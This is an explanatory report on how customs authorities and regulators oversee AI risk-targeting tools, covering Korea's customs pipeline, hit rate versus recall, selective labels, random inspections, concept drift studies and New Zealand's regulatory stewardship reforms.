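# Oversight of AI tools used by public regulators and customs authorities

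## What the tools do and who oversees them

Customs authorities and public regulators enforce rules on far more activity than they can check. Customs authorities collect duties and keep out prohibited goods, while regulators supervise fields such as food, water, transport or product safety. Both now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose which shipments, firms or people to inspect or audit, a task called targeting. Software also suggests tariff codes, compares prices, reads X-ray images and drafts text. Overseeing these tools means checking whether they direct officials to the right cases, correcting them when they do not, and giving the people affected a way to contest the result.

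The tools differ in where their instructions come from. Hand-written risk rules, such as "inspect every first shipment from a new importer", come from officials. Predictive AI learns from past cases to score, classify or forecast new ones. Generative AI produces text or other content, such as a summary or a draft rule.

Hand-written rules came first and had their own problems. The US tax service once tried to encode tax law and its auditors' know-how as if-then rules, according to *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), a report by the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body of customs administrations. The tax code proved too intricate, the assessments were often wrong, and human auditors had to step in. (China Customs paid for the report, which did not go through the WCO's formal approval.) But anyone can read rules and object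 to them, which helps overseers. Staff may be unable to get a usable reason for a score from a large neural network, so they have to judge it mostly by its results. They need to check generated text against the law or documents behind it.

### One import through customs

South Korea is a convenient example because its customs service uses AI at almost every step and teaches its methods to other countries. *Customs agency hosts workshop in Seoul for 5 Central Asian states* (Yoon, 2026) reports on one such course in November 2026. In *Strengthening Supply Chains through Efficiency, Resilience, AI and Environmental Performance*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, describes the Korean tools as integrated services, no longer isolated pilots. However, most of the detail comes from the customs service's own officials, who have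 an interest in presenting the tools favourably.

Suppose a company in Seoul orders a container of bicycle lamps. Before the company declares the goods, customs officers can use the ship's arrival report and manifest (the list of cargo on board) to select the vessel for a search or the container for sealing. The company then files a declaration of what the goods are, where they come from and what they cost.

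The declaration needs a tariff code, which determines the rate of duty. Codes come from the Harmonized System (HS), the international list of goods on which countries build their tariffs. An importer might file the lamps as lighting or as bicycle parts, and the two may carry different rates. Korea has a predictive model that suggests a code based on the item's name and description. According to Korea Customs Service's *Transforming Customs Procedures Through Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the model learns from codes in earlier declarations and from the decisions of the service's classification committee. The committee's decisions are presumably more reliable, since old declarations include importers' mistakes.

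Customs authorities also check the declared value. Duty is usually a percentage of it, so a false low price saves the importer money. The Korean service has a search tool for import prices and compares an item's unit price with prices worldwide. An unusual price is only a reason to ask questions, because the buyer may have won a discount or belong to the same group as the seller. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Customs Service to Fully Streamline Submission of Tax Data* describes a batch system through which importers send in the data behind their prices, including indirect payments and dealings with related parties. The service planned to spare firms that do this faithfully from audits and investigations.

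Generative AI has a small part at this step. *Technology-Driven, Robust Customs Administration* (Kim, 2025) describes a pilot service that answers questions on customs valuation. The service retrieves relevant documents, and a language model writes an answer from them. Six IT experts built this and other pilots between April and July 2025.

If the company claims a lower duty under a trade agreement, it also needs a certificate of origin. An image-recognition model finds the stamps and signatures on the certificate and measures how closely they resemble those on file.

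The Korea Customs Service uses written rules, random selection and AI together to decide what to inspect, according to Jeong's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Risk Management of Korea Customs Service* (2025). The rules set inspection rates based on a trader's compliance record and its grade as an authorised economic operator, a status for firms that customs has vetted. They also exempt large companies that the system has selected repeatedly. The predictive model adds a risk score, which estimates how likely a case is to break the rules or how much is at stake if it does. The first such model for imports went into use in 2019 and was trained on declarations and detected breaches. A 2021 version added results from investigations and audits. Later models cover general cargo, passengers and express parcels. The cargo model looks for risky combinations, such as a certain freight forwarder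 with a certain consignor and storage site.

If the score is high, the lamps go to inspection, perhaps through an X-ray scanner with its own image-reading model. A low score means fast release, and since 2020 the system has cleared low-risk import declarations automatically. This is attractive because of the volume of trade. South Koreans' direct purchases from abroad came to 180 million shipments in 2024, 88% more than in 2022, according to *Korea Customs Service to Block Illegal Overseas Direct Purchases with AI* (Financial News, 2025).

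When an officer opens a container, the recorded outcome becomes a label that the model learns from. In Korea, the result is fed back automatically. Shipments that nobody chose to inspect have no label. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

Customs can still audit an importer after releasing its goods. In Korea, software compiles company profiles for auditors from internal and external data, covering finances, trading history and business partners. Another tool scores taxpayers for the risk of non-payment by combining a predictive model with factors that officials chose. Audits can extend well beyond the original suspicion. The law firm Shin & Kim describes a yearly review of importers for evasion of anti-dumping duties, which are extra charges on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. The Korea Customs Service picks companies by analysing their prices, suppliers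 and changes of origin, then examines everything from tariff codes to foreign exchange records. Individual officers have also begun to build generative tools for this work. Herald Business' *Korea Customs Service honors top government innovation cases* (2026) lists a chatbot for origin certificates and a model for analysing exports with disguised origins.

### The same steps at a regulator

Governments are also applying AI to the drafting of laws. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* covers Lex, a British government generative AI system that searches UK law and writes explanatory notes for bills. Germany's statistical office is developing a tool to predict what a draft law will cost those who must comply with it. The tool finds the passages that change costs and sorts them into low-cost and high-cost. Software then estimates the low costs, and people work out the high ones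 by hand. This division of labour is sensible, but it places most of the risk in the sorting, because if the model marks a high-cost passage as low-cost, no person will make the estimate that might have exposed the error.

Licensing authorities also use automated checks. The OECD's *Regulatory design & delivery* reports that Israel's Corporations Authority used to take 45 days to confirm that a non-profit organisation was in good standing. With automated checks it takes one hour, and staff review only the cases that the system flags. Korea's food safety ministry approved about 80,000 food imports automatically in 2024. OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation, notes that a separate body, the National Food Safety Information Service, monitors whether the automatic clearances were appropriate.

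Regulators have to monitor the market once firms are operating. Denmark's SAFE tool searches online shops in 16 European countries for dangerous products by matching pictures and text against official safety alerts. Users' corrections help train the tool.

The payments agency of the Italian province of Trento subsidises farmers for practices such as mowing by hand, and inspects a selection of their land. With the OECD's help, it used a predictive model to find out which of its written risk criteria picked out the bad claims, and then revised the criteria. This arrangement is easier to oversee than most because the model's findings were put into criteria that people can read. Peru's water regulator automates a later task, writing the inspection report. Software composes the report from the values that inspectors enter in tables, and specialists validate the text.

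The last stage is enforcement, which means choosing a warning, a fine or a closure. SAFE stops before this stage. Its findings are used to warn national authorities about products on sale, and those authorities decide what to do.

### Hit rate and recall

Two easily confused numbers measure how well a targeting tool works. The hit rate, or precision, is the share of inspected cases where inspectors find a breach. Recall is the share of all breaches that inspections find.

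Suppose 200 of 10,000 import declarations are false. A model picks 500 for inspection, and officers find that 100 of them are false. The hit rate, or the share of inspected declarations that are false, is 20%. Recall, or the share of all false declarations that the inspections find, is 50%. If customs had picked 500 declarations at random, it would have found about 10 false ones, because 2% of all declarations are false. The model therefore finds about ten times as many false declarations as random selection would, but it misses half of them and selects 400 honest declarations for inspection.

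The table adds other ways of handling the same 10,000 declarations. In one, a cautious use of the model, officers inspect only the 50 declarations it scores highest and find that 40 are false. Accuracy here means the share of all 10,000 declarations that the selection correctly sorts as false or honest.

| Inspections | False declarations found | Hit rate | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
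| None | 0 | – | 0% | 98% |
| 500 by lot | about 10 | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| The model's top 50 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 98% |
| The model's top 500 | 100 | 20% | 50% | 95% |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 100% | 2% |

An agency can thus raise its hit rate from 20% to 80% by inspecting less and letting more fraud through. Accuracy is a worse guide. The World Customs Organization lists it first among its measures for AI models, yet in this example a system that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, making it more accurate than the model that finds half the fraud. None of the figures reflects the money involved, so a mislabelled box of lamps counts as much as a shipload of untaxed fuel.

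In practice, customs knows only that it inspected 500 declarations and found 100 false ones, not that 200 are false in total. This is enough to calculate the hit rate, but recall also requires an estimate of how many false declarations were among the other 9,500. The direct way to get one is to inspect a random sample of the released shipments. If officers opened 475 of them, or one in twenty, they would expect to find about 5 false declarations, which suggests about 100 in the whole group. With a count that small, the true recall could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 75%, so an agency needs a larger sample or results from many months. Elsewhere, the WCO report lists a reduced need for random inspections among the benefits of AI, but an authority that abolished them would lose its best evidence of what the model misses, though it would save some labour.

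### Who can see what

The tools have three levels of oversight: the official handling the case, the agency's managers and data staff, and external auditors, courts and parliament.

The official sees one declaration, its score and, after an inspection, the goods. An arrangement has a human in the loop if the tool's output takes effect only after such a review. The official can then override the tool, meaning depart from its recommendation. Officials know things that the data omit, such as that a war has just closed a trade route, but they may also accept the tool's output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. Even a careful official cannot tell from one file that the scores are too high for a whole class of traders. Where low-risk goods clear automatically, no official reviews them, so review can spare an honest importer a needless inspection but cannot catch fraud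 that the model scored as low-risk.

Managers and data staff see how many cases the model flags in total, how many turn out to be breaches, and how often officers override it. They can also order a random sample, which a front-line officer usually cannot. According to Kim, Korea's Customs Border Targeting Center builds the risk models, while the bureaus for clearance, audit and investigation ask for new tools and give feedback on existing ones. The WCO recommends that data specialists document each model's assumptions and outcomes for auditors and report its performance to senior management. The weakness at this level is that the agency evaluates its own models. Korea Customs Service states that its risk models perform better than traditional selection methods, but neither it nor Jeong gives a hit rate or recall alongside the claim, so outsiders cannot check it, though it may well be true.

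Among those outsiders, a court has the narrowest view because it sees only a single disputed decision. In the Supreme Court of Korea's *2025두34241 관세등부과처분취소* (2025), for example, an importer contested duties imposed by Incheon customs and lost. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a judge reviews the law and the facts of one assessment, in that instance under a trade agreement with seasonal tariffs. Importers who gain when a model misses something have no reason to sue, so lawsuits may expose wrongful charges but will hardly ever expose missed fraud.

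Public auditors and other investigators can look across many cases and demand records. In Taiwan, in another case without AI, an inquiry led to a new check on express parcels. The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates public bodies, held the inquiry after three customs officials failed to move some taxable air fryers from the express channel to an ordinary declaration. Its *監察院財政及經濟委員會調查報告結案情形一覽表* (2025), a list of closed cases, records that since January 2024 supervisors at Keelung customs have held back a sample of the express parcels exempt from document review and inspection, scanned them again and kept a record. An authority that clears goods by algorithm could use the same check.

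Parliament writes the law and approves the spending. *GovTech for Fiscal Sustainability* (Han, 2026) puts the Korean service's investment in AI for 2027 to 2030 at 76 million US dollars. It adds that a human in the loop and accountability "remain essential". Legislators can see the cost in a budget, but they have to ask the agency what the tools find and miss.

Work at every level depends on monitoring, feedback and capacity. Monitoring means regularly measuring a tool's results, in released cases as well as inspected ones, so that staff notice errors and drift (a change in trade or behaviour that makes the model less accurate). Feedback means sending inspection results, overrides and successful appeals back to the people who maintain the model and the rules. Capacity means having the staff, skill, time and authority to question a tool and change it. Korean customs has invested in skills.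 Kim counts 160 trainees and 56 data projects in a programme for data experts that began in 2017. The service's training institute is also strengthening its course in reading X-ray images, according to Herald Business' *Dedicated facility and in-house simulation program aim to sharpen border security expertise*, and officers who can read a scan unaided are able to disagree with the software.

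## Models and simulations: how inspection results shape the next prediction

A targeting model learns from past inspections, and its scores then decide which inspections come next. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, set this out as a weekly cycle:

1. A batch of import declarations arrives.
2. Software trains the model on the declarations that officers have inspected so far.
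3. The model gives each new declaration a fraud score and an estimate of the extra duty that an inspection would bring in.
4. Officers inspect the highest-ranked declarations, as many as they have time for.
5. They record what they found, and these labels join the training data for the following week.

Inspections tend to correct risk scores that are too high, but not scores that are too low. If the model scores an honest importer too high, officers open the goods and find nothing wrong, and retraining on that result lowers the score. If it scores a dishonest importer too low, nobody opens the goods, so there is no result to raise the score and the model can keep missing the same fraud however often staff retrain it.

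### Selective labels

To define the problem formally, let Y be 1 for a false declaration and 0 for an honest one. Let S be 1 if officers inspect the declaration and 0 if they release it. Customs learns Y only where S = 1. If F is the number of false declarations found and M the number missed, then:

- hit rate = P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = F / declarations inspected
- recall = P(S = 1 | Y = 1) = F / (F + M)

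Officers did not inspect any of the cases counted in M, so M is unknown. In the example of 10,000 declarations, officers found 100 false ones in 500 inspections. M could therefore be anything from 0 to 9,500, and recall anything from 1% to 100%.

The hit rate can even stay steady while fraud grows. Suppose 60 of the 100 missed declarations use a new fraud route that the model scores low. If the route grows to 300 declarations a round while everything else stays the same, officers still find 100 false declarations in 500 inspections. The hit rate stays at 20%, while recall falls from 50% to 23%.

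Selective labels also make it hard to test a replacement model on old records. Suppose a new model picks 500 declarations from the same batch. Officers inspected 300 of these and found 80 false, but did not inspect the other 200. The new model's hit rate could be anywhere from 16% to 56%, so the agency cannot tell whether it beats the current rate of 20%.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates the same difficulty with loans, since a lender observes repayment only on loans it granted. He credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with the term "selective labels" and discusses newer proofs by Ben-Michael and colleagues that old records can only bound how an untried system compares with one in use, but that a randomised trial can measure the difference between two systems both in use. Customs could randomly assign half of incoming declarations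 to each of two models and give each model the same number of inspections. Because both halves should contain about the same amount of fraud, the model that finds more fraud also misses less.

### Inspecting some goods by lot

An authority can also break the loop by choosing some inspections at random. Researchers use "exploitation" to mean inspecting the cases with the highest scores, and "exploration" to mean inspecting to gain new information.

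Suppose customs keeps 450 inspections for the model's top picks and draws the other 50 at random from the roughly 9,500 low-scored declarations. Each draw has a 60 in 9,500 chance, or 0.63%, of selecting a declaration that uses the new fraud route. The chance that all 50 miss the route is 0.9937^50, or about 73%, so the chance of selecting at least one such declaration is 27%. Over ten similar rounds, that chance rises to 96%. Without random inspections, it is zero for as long as these declarations' scores stay low.

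One false declaration is not enough for the model to learn the route, though. Ten rounds would turn up about three, still too few to change a model trained on thousands of labels. A person then has to work out what the three have in common and order inspections of similar goods. Those inspections produce the labels the model needs.

### What the replays found

To count what a model misses, researchers need the true answer for every declaration. They have obtained it mainly from countries that inspected nearly all their imports. In the studies below, a model chooses from old declarations and the researchers look up what officers found at the time.

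Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) used 1.9 million Nigerian customs declarations from 2013 to 2017. Their model, DATE, first builds 100 small decision trees, which sort declarations by conditions such as "over 100 kg and more than five items". A neural network then learns how much each combination of conditions matters for a given importer and tariff code. It estimates both the probability of fraud and the extra duty.

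The researchers trained DATE on the earlier years and tested it on 2017, when 2.24% of declarations were false. With 1% of declarations inspected, 92.7% of those it selected were false (the hit rate). It caught 41.3% of all false declarations and recovered 45.0% of the available revenue. Ranking declarations by expected duty instead raised the share of revenue recovered to 49.3% but cut the hit rate to 82.3%. XGBoost, a standard decision-tree program, had a hit rate of 90.0% but recovered only 24.6% of the revenue. Choosing the importers with the worst records gave a hit rate of 11.4%.

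With 10% inspected, DATE's hit rate dropped to 20.2% and its recall rose to 90.3%. The model was still working well, because even a perfect model could not exceed a hit rate of 22.4% at that inspection rate. Hit rates from authorities that inspect different shares of their trade are therefore not comparable.

Because of a technical fault, the false declarations in the data contained the values officers had corrected after inspection, not those importers had first declared. The model may therefore have learned partly from the inspection results. When the researchers scaled these values down to about 60%, the hit rate at a 1% inspection rate hardly changed, but the revenue recovered at a 5% inspection rate fell from 84% to about 77%. This is somewhat reassuring, although uniform scaling cannot restore the values each importer first declared.

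The WCO offers DATE to its members, and Nigeria began a trial at two ports in March 2020. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reported that the model detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. The replay gives nearly the same ratio (92.7% is 41 times 2.24%), so the reported figure may not come from the ports. Kim, Mai and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DATE, later wrote that they had learned during live piloting that drift could be fatal to its performance.

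Most authorities have far fewer labels than Nigeria had. In *GraphFC*, Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023) cite figures showing that around 40% of 90 countries physically inspect less than 5% of transactions. Their model, also called GraphFC, links declarations that share an importer or a tariff code, so it can also learn from declarations without labels. They tested it on 1.4 to 2.4 million records from each of three unnamed countries, hiding all but 5% of the training labels. The table shows the results when officers inspect the top 1%.

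| Country | Share of declarations that are false | DATE: hit rate / recall | GraphFC: hit rate / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 4.5% / 3.7% | 4.5% / 3.5% |
| B | 4.1% | 15.2% / 6.1% | 40.1% / 16.2% |
| C | 8.2% | 80.3% / 8.5% | 86.9% / 9.2% |

GraphFC helps a great deal in country B, a little in C and not at all in A. In C, nearly nine in ten inspections find fraud, but more than nine in ten frauds go undetected, mainly because officers inspect so little. The test was easier than real customs work in that the researchers chose at random which labels to keep, so the remaining 5% represented all trade. An authority that inspects 5% usually picks the suspicious cases. The study therefore shows how models perform with few labels, but not how they perform when those labels come from cases picked on suspicion.

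Kim, Mai and colleagues ran a more realistic test by letting the model's choices determine which labels it received later. They replayed four or five years of records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. The simulated authority began by inspecting everything and cut its inspections to 10% over several weeks. One version used DATE to choose every inspection, and the other chose a tenth of them at random. Revenue here is a share of the maximum that the same number of inspections could have recovered.

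In country T, DATE alone recovered 15.6% and the mixed version 56.7%. The difference was small in M (59.6% against 61.5%) and in N (83.2% against 84.0%). A more elaborate form of exploration, which selected varied declarations with uncertain predictions, added at most about one percentage point to the mixed version's result. The researchers advise customs authorities to start with a simple method. Exploration brought no gain on a year of artificial data.

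The records from T show how the feedback loop narrows inspections to a few importers. DATE alone used 410,949 inspections on 1,392 of the roughly 133,000 importers in the data. The mixed version used 41,100 exploratory inspections to look at 8,744 importers, and its model then found better targets among them. Among the picks that only one version made, 36.4% of the mixed version's were fraudulent, compared with 5.9% of those from DATE alone, which is below the country's overall fraud rate of 8.2%.

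One importer in the replay had made 59 declarations since 2015 without being inspected, and eight of them were false. An exploratory check in August 2017 found a fraud worth $71 in extra tax. The model learned from that result and later flagged two more frauds by the same importer, one worth $2,387. The mixed version selected 1,652 importers with this pattern of occasional fraud for inspection, while DATE alone selected only 74 of them.

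### Drift

Country T did badly partly because its trade changed. Two countries supplied most of one type of goods in 2015, for example, but a third had taken over by 2017. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, studied how much exploration such changes call for. They used the same three countries and a fourth, C, which may not be the C in the GraphFC study. The simulated authorities inspected 10% of declarations, but only 2% in M, where fraud was rare and easy to detect.

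Their method, ADAPT, compares each new batch with the previous four weeks using the earth mover's distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another if they were piles of earth. This gives a drift score from 0 to 1. ADAPT then sets the share of random inspections close to that score, favouring shares that have recently produced good hit rates. The table gives the share of achievable revenue in the last six months of each replay. For the best fixed mix, the researchers chose the share of random inspections with hindsight.

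| Country | Model only | Best fixed mix | ADAPT | Random only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 28.8% | 37.7% (20% random) | 36.6% | 10.6% |
| T | 10.9% | 64.4% (10% random) | 56.5% | 9.8% |
| M | 96.6% | 96.6% (none random) | 88.6% | 1.8% |
| N | 77.6% | 77.6% (none random) | 75.0% | 8.7% |

In T, a model that selected inspections only by its own scores eventually did about as well as random selection. This happened even though the simulation kept retraining it, so retraining does not solve the problem if the labels come only from the model's own selections. The loss was greatest among new importers, from whom the model alone recovered 1.1% of the possible revenue, compared with 13.2% for ADAPT. In M and N, however, exploration cost money. The earlier study had found a slight benefit there, but it used a different model and, in M, a higher inspection rate.

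The drift score is a useful warning because it needs no labels. In T, the model's revenue tended to fall as the score rose (a correlation of −0.55), but the link was weaker in C (−0.23). The score was around 0.2 in both C and N towards the end, but exploration helped only in C. A high score means that trade has changed, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle the change. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) finds a similar limit across the field. All the detection methods can identify when a change happens, but very few can identify where in the data it lies or how the data differ from before.

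Fraud also changes because people try to avoid detection. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), fraudsters sometimes retry old methods to check whether the system still catches them. A customs service that trains its model only on recent data could miss an old method when fraudsters return to it.

None of these replays includes traders' reactions. The importers in the records expected an inspection nearly every time, and some would presumably cheat more if the rate fell to 10%. The labels may also be less reliable than the studies assume, since officers who inspect everything have little time for each shipment.

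### Models that use no inspection results

Two studies avoid selective labels by looking for unusual patterns in trade data. *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025) searches for rising volumes combined with collapsing unit prices, which it treats as a sign of misdeclared plastic waste, and turns the results into watchlists for inspectors. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) ranks suspicious trades in a similar way, and states that its risk score is statistical and does not confirm illegal activity.

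Such methods can point to goods that officers have never inspected. But they can miss fraud that looks like ordinary trade, and the unusual trade they flag is often legal. In the Nigerian replay, a program that only looked for outliers had a hit rate of 5.6%, compared with 92.7% for DATE. Nobody can calculate a watchlist's hit rate or recall without inspections, either. A watchlist is best used as another source of exploratory inspections, alongside a random sample.

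### The cost of random checks

Managers may object that random inspections lose revenue and delay honest traders. The example allows a rough estimate of both effects. The model's top 50 picks include 40 false declarations, so the other 450 include 60, or 13%. If declarations with higher scores are more likely to be false, at most 13% of the lowest-scored 50 are false, and dropping them loses at most about 7 finds a round. The random draws recover about one find every two rounds. Officers still carry out 500 inspections, so the number of honest declarations they inspect rises only from 400 to about 406.

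However, the burden shifts to traders with low scores, including firms that have worked hard to earn them. Customs could spare them some delay by scanning goods or checking documents instead of opening containers. A scan will not reveal a false price, so the check has to suit the type of fraud.

The loss of revenue is a stronger objection. In M, ADAPT recovered 8 percentage points less than the model alone, which matters to a government that depends on customs duties. Exploration was unnecessary in M, but the researchers knew this only because officers there had inspected nearly everything. An authority that inspects 10% cannot be sure whether it resembles M or T. A falling hit rate would give some warning, but it could also mean that there is less fraud to find.

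The US tax service has faced this trade-off for years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes its two kinds of audit. Targeted audits examine suspicious returns, while random audits examine about 15,000 returns a year. The service uses the random audits to estimate unpaid tax and to train one of its main risk models. That model is not trained on the targeted audits, so its own selections cannot narrow its training data. Critics say the random audits burden honest taxpayers, and there has been pressure to cut them.

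Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and estimate unpaid tax, using random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield brought in good revenue but gave badly biased estimates of unpaid tax. Even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias. They also designed a method that gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection but leaves every return some chance. It provides unbiased estimates and similar revenue, though the estimates vary more from year to year.

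### A monitoring routine

These results suggest a routine that most authorities could run, starting with record-keeping. Jo (2026), in *Data Governance as the Foundation for AI in Customs*, writes that many customs services want to adopt models before they have reliable data. Jo manages the WCO's data analysis project, which also promotes DATE. For monitoring, a service must keep both the importer's original declaration and the corrected one, and record whether a rule, a model, an officer or a random draw chose each inspection. It also needs to know each declaration's chance of selection.

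Officers should not know which inspections were chosen at random, because they may search less carefully if they expect to find nothing. Customs can also sample some groups more heavily. Suppose new importers account for 2,000 of the 9,500 low-scored declarations and for 50 of the 60 on the new fraud route. If 30 of the 50 random inspections target new importers, the chance of catching the route in one round doubles to about 54%.

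Staff can then estimate recall by weighting each find by the inverse of its chance of selection (the Horvitz–Thompson estimator). If they draw 50 of 9,500 declarations with equal probability, each false one they find counts as 190. Ten rounds give a sample about as large as the 475 inspections in the earlier example, so if recall is 50%, the margin of error again runs from roughly 30% to 75%. After a hundred rounds, it narrows to about 43% to 57%. A large port might complete a hundred rounds in months, while a small one would need years or a bigger sample per round.

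A single round of inspections gives little information. If 50 random inspections find nothing, as many as 6% of the released declarations, or about 550, could still be false. Customs also has to set its margin of error for recall rather than for the overall fraud rate. US guidance from 2018, which Henderson and colleagues cite, asked agencies to estimate their rate of improper payments to within 3%. If customs applied a margin of three percentage points to its overall fraud rate of 2%, it would need fewer than 100 random inspections, which would reveal almost nothing about recall.

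Drift tests do not need inspection results, so they can run every week on the declarations. Recall takes longer to measure because some labels arrive late, such as those from audits after release. Staff should revise the recall figures for earlier months as those audits finish.

Finally, the authority should decide in advance what will make it act, so that the team that built the model does not later have to argue for withdrawing it. The table lists four proposed triggers.

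| Signal | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The drift score rises but inspection results hold steady | Trade has changed and the model is coping so far | Increase the random sample for a few weeks |
| Random inspections find several similar breaches | A new fraud route | Inspect similar goods, then retrain with the new labels |
| Estimated recall falls by more than the margin of error | The model is missing more fraud | Retrain, and compare the old and new versions on declarations split by lot |
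| The model's picks do no better than random ones | The model no longer helps | Withdraw it and return to written rules and random selection |

The last trigger would have caught the failure in country T, where the model's hit rate in the final six months was no better than that of random selection.

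## Systems approaches to regulatory quality

Systems approaches judge a tool by its effect on the whole regulatory system, meaning the rules, agencies, practices and regulated parties that shape behaviour in one field. Monitoring a new model can show that it finds more fraud than the old one, but whether the country has less fraud, safer imports or faster trade also depends on how traders respond, what managers reward and what other agencies do.

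### Parts and wholes

*Systems thinking and regulatory governance* (van der Heijden, 2020) distinguishes between systematic and systemic views of a regulatory system. An agency with a systematic view divides the system into parts, such as licensing, inspection and enforcement, and improves each one in the belief that this will improve the whole. An agency with a systemic view looks at how the parts interact, and expects that improving one part will sometimes make the whole worse.

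In New Zealand, education, building and fire safety rules set contradictory requirements for the height of door handles in early childhood centres, so centres could not in practice comply with them all. Someone checking each rule separately might have found nothing wrong with any of them. *Regulatory Stewardship* (Kudrna, 2025) takes this example from a government review.

Theorists call a property emergent if it belongs to the whole and not to any single part. A traffic jam is emergent because you can't find it by examining the cars one at a time. Van der Heijden illustrates emergence in regulation with Timothy Lytton's study of a 2011 listeria outbreak in the United States that killed 33 people. Investigators traced the outbreak to one cantaloupe farm, but Lytton concluded that its full scale resulted from the interplay of many firms, agencies, laws and customary practices.

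Parts of a system often interact through feedback loops, in which the result of an action affects later actions. Balancing feedback pushes a system back towards a steady state. For example, if more firms break a rule, the regulator inspects more, and breaches fall again. Reinforcing feedback pushes the system further from that state. If some firms cut corners because they think compliance costs too much, others may come to see the cost the same way and cut corners too.

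Delays make feedback loops harder to manage. A regulator that doubles its inspections and sees no change within a month may double them again, then have far too many once the first increase takes effect. Van der Heijden cites a warning from the management writer Peter Senge that aggressive action often produces instability. Customs runs this risk if it keeps adjusting a model before its audit results come in.

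### Stewardship in New Zealand

New Zealand has written a version of the systemic view into law. Since 2013, the heads of its government departments have had a duty of regulatory stewardship, which means monitoring and maintaining a regulatory system over its whole life. The Treasury expects departments to do this without waiting for a minister to tell them to (van der Heijden, 2021, *Regulatory Stewardship*).

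*Policy Quarterly*'s *Regulating regulation* (2026), a special issue on the country's experience, calls the older habit "set and forget". Parliament passed laws, but nobody had clear responsibility for maintaining those already in force. In 2014 the Productivity Commission, then a government research body, reported on the consequences. According to Kudrna, two thirds of agencies had to work with outdated legislation. Government spending had an annual budget, but regulation had no equivalent and no single minister or agency in charge. Ayto's *Still the Poor Cousin* (2026) finds that these points broadly still stand. The country's Acts also grew from 11 million words in the early 1980s to nearly 24 million in 2024, so there is more to maintain. Agencies can easily neglect a predictive model in the same way, because it keeps producing scores whether or not anyone maintains it.

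New Zealand's government created the Ministry for Regulation in 2024, following a coalition agreement between the National and ACT parties, and closed the Productivity Commission. The Treasury had advised that other arrangements, such as a branded business unit, would have significant advantages over a separate ministry. The new ministry reviews regulation in particular sectors and issues guidance, including on AI. Its review of agricultural and horticultural products found out-of-date risk models, but also overlapping laws and inconsistent enforcement, which a check of the models alone would have missed.

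New Zealand's Regulatory Standards Act 2025 requires bills to come with a statement on whether they are consistent with principles of good regulation, and a new board reviews the quality of these statements. The board can also examine existing laws, after a complaint or on its own initiative, and publishes its assessments. In the New Zealand Government's *Regulatory Standards Act takes effect, Board ready for work* (2026), the regulation minister, David Seymour, argues that voters will now be able to see who imposes costs on them and why.

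The Act is politically contested, and its support is uncertain. The election of November 2026 left the governing parties one seat short of a majority, according to the Associated Press's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026). Seymour's case for the Act is mostly about the liberty and property that people lose to regulation, whereas a steward also needs to know what harm a rule prevents. The Act may also do little for someone with a complaint about an algorithm. The board takes complaints about legislation, so an importer who believes a risk model singles it out would probably have to complain elsewhere.

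Laws and ministries matter only if they change how agencies behave. McMinn (2026) argues in *Don't Build a Profession, Govern a System* that leadership and governance now hold regulators back more than a lack of training does. He writes that training tends to get the attention because it is easy to fund and count. Changes in how an agency makes decisions have more influence on results, but they are slow and hard to credit to any one measure.

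His main case is the New Zealand Transport Agency, whose regulatory failures led to an outside review in 2019. The agency had recruited senior leaders mainly for their customer service and operational skills, and it treated the people it regulated as customers. Lower-level staff often had regulatory expertise, but executives did not always hear them, and at one point nobody on the executive team represented the regulatory function. Training these staff further would not have solved the problem. A customs agency would have a similar problem if an officer rightly doubted a model's scores but had nobody senior to tell.

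McMinn's other case is the Pike River coal mine, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. A royal commission attributed the ineffective regulation to a lack of national leadership and shared governance, and the government responded by creating a separate safety regulator, WorkSafe. But the commission also found too little expertise, especially at senior levels, so it is hard to separate the effects of weak leadership from those of limited expertise.

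Two known failures cannot show how often poor leadership causes failure, or whether well-led regulators do better. McMinn also works for the Ministry for Regulation, whose role he defends. He acknowledges, though, that the 2013 duty and a set of government expectations from 2017 brought "only modest and uneven change", partly, he argues, because public finance law rewards chief executives for managing their own agency's exposure and for treating dependence on other agencies as a risk. He presents the claim that the new ministry will do better as a hypothesis.

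### The loops around a targeting model

The types of feedback come from van der Heijden, and McMinn describes similar pressures on regulators from throughput measures, counts of activity and gaps between agencies. Neither studied customs targeting, so applying these ideas to a customs model is an inference. The numbers below are only illustrations.

Traders adapt to targeting. When officers open more shipments of a certain kind, some dishonest traders give up, which is the deterrence customs wants. Others change their route, supplier or description of the goods, and this displacement only moves the fraud. In the earlier example, officers inspect 500 of 10,000 declarations and find 100 of the 200 false ones. Suppose 40 of the false declarations they would have caught then disappear from the model's selections.

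| | Before | Deterrence: 40 become honest | Displacement: 40 move to a route the model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declarations in total | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| Found | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Missed | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Recall | 50% | 38% | 30% |

The hit rate falls by the same amount in both cases. Recall falls even when inspections have reduced fraud by a fifth, because the traders who stopped committing fraud were the ones the model was good at catching. A manager who looked only at these two measures would mistake successful deterrence for a failing model and might replace the model.

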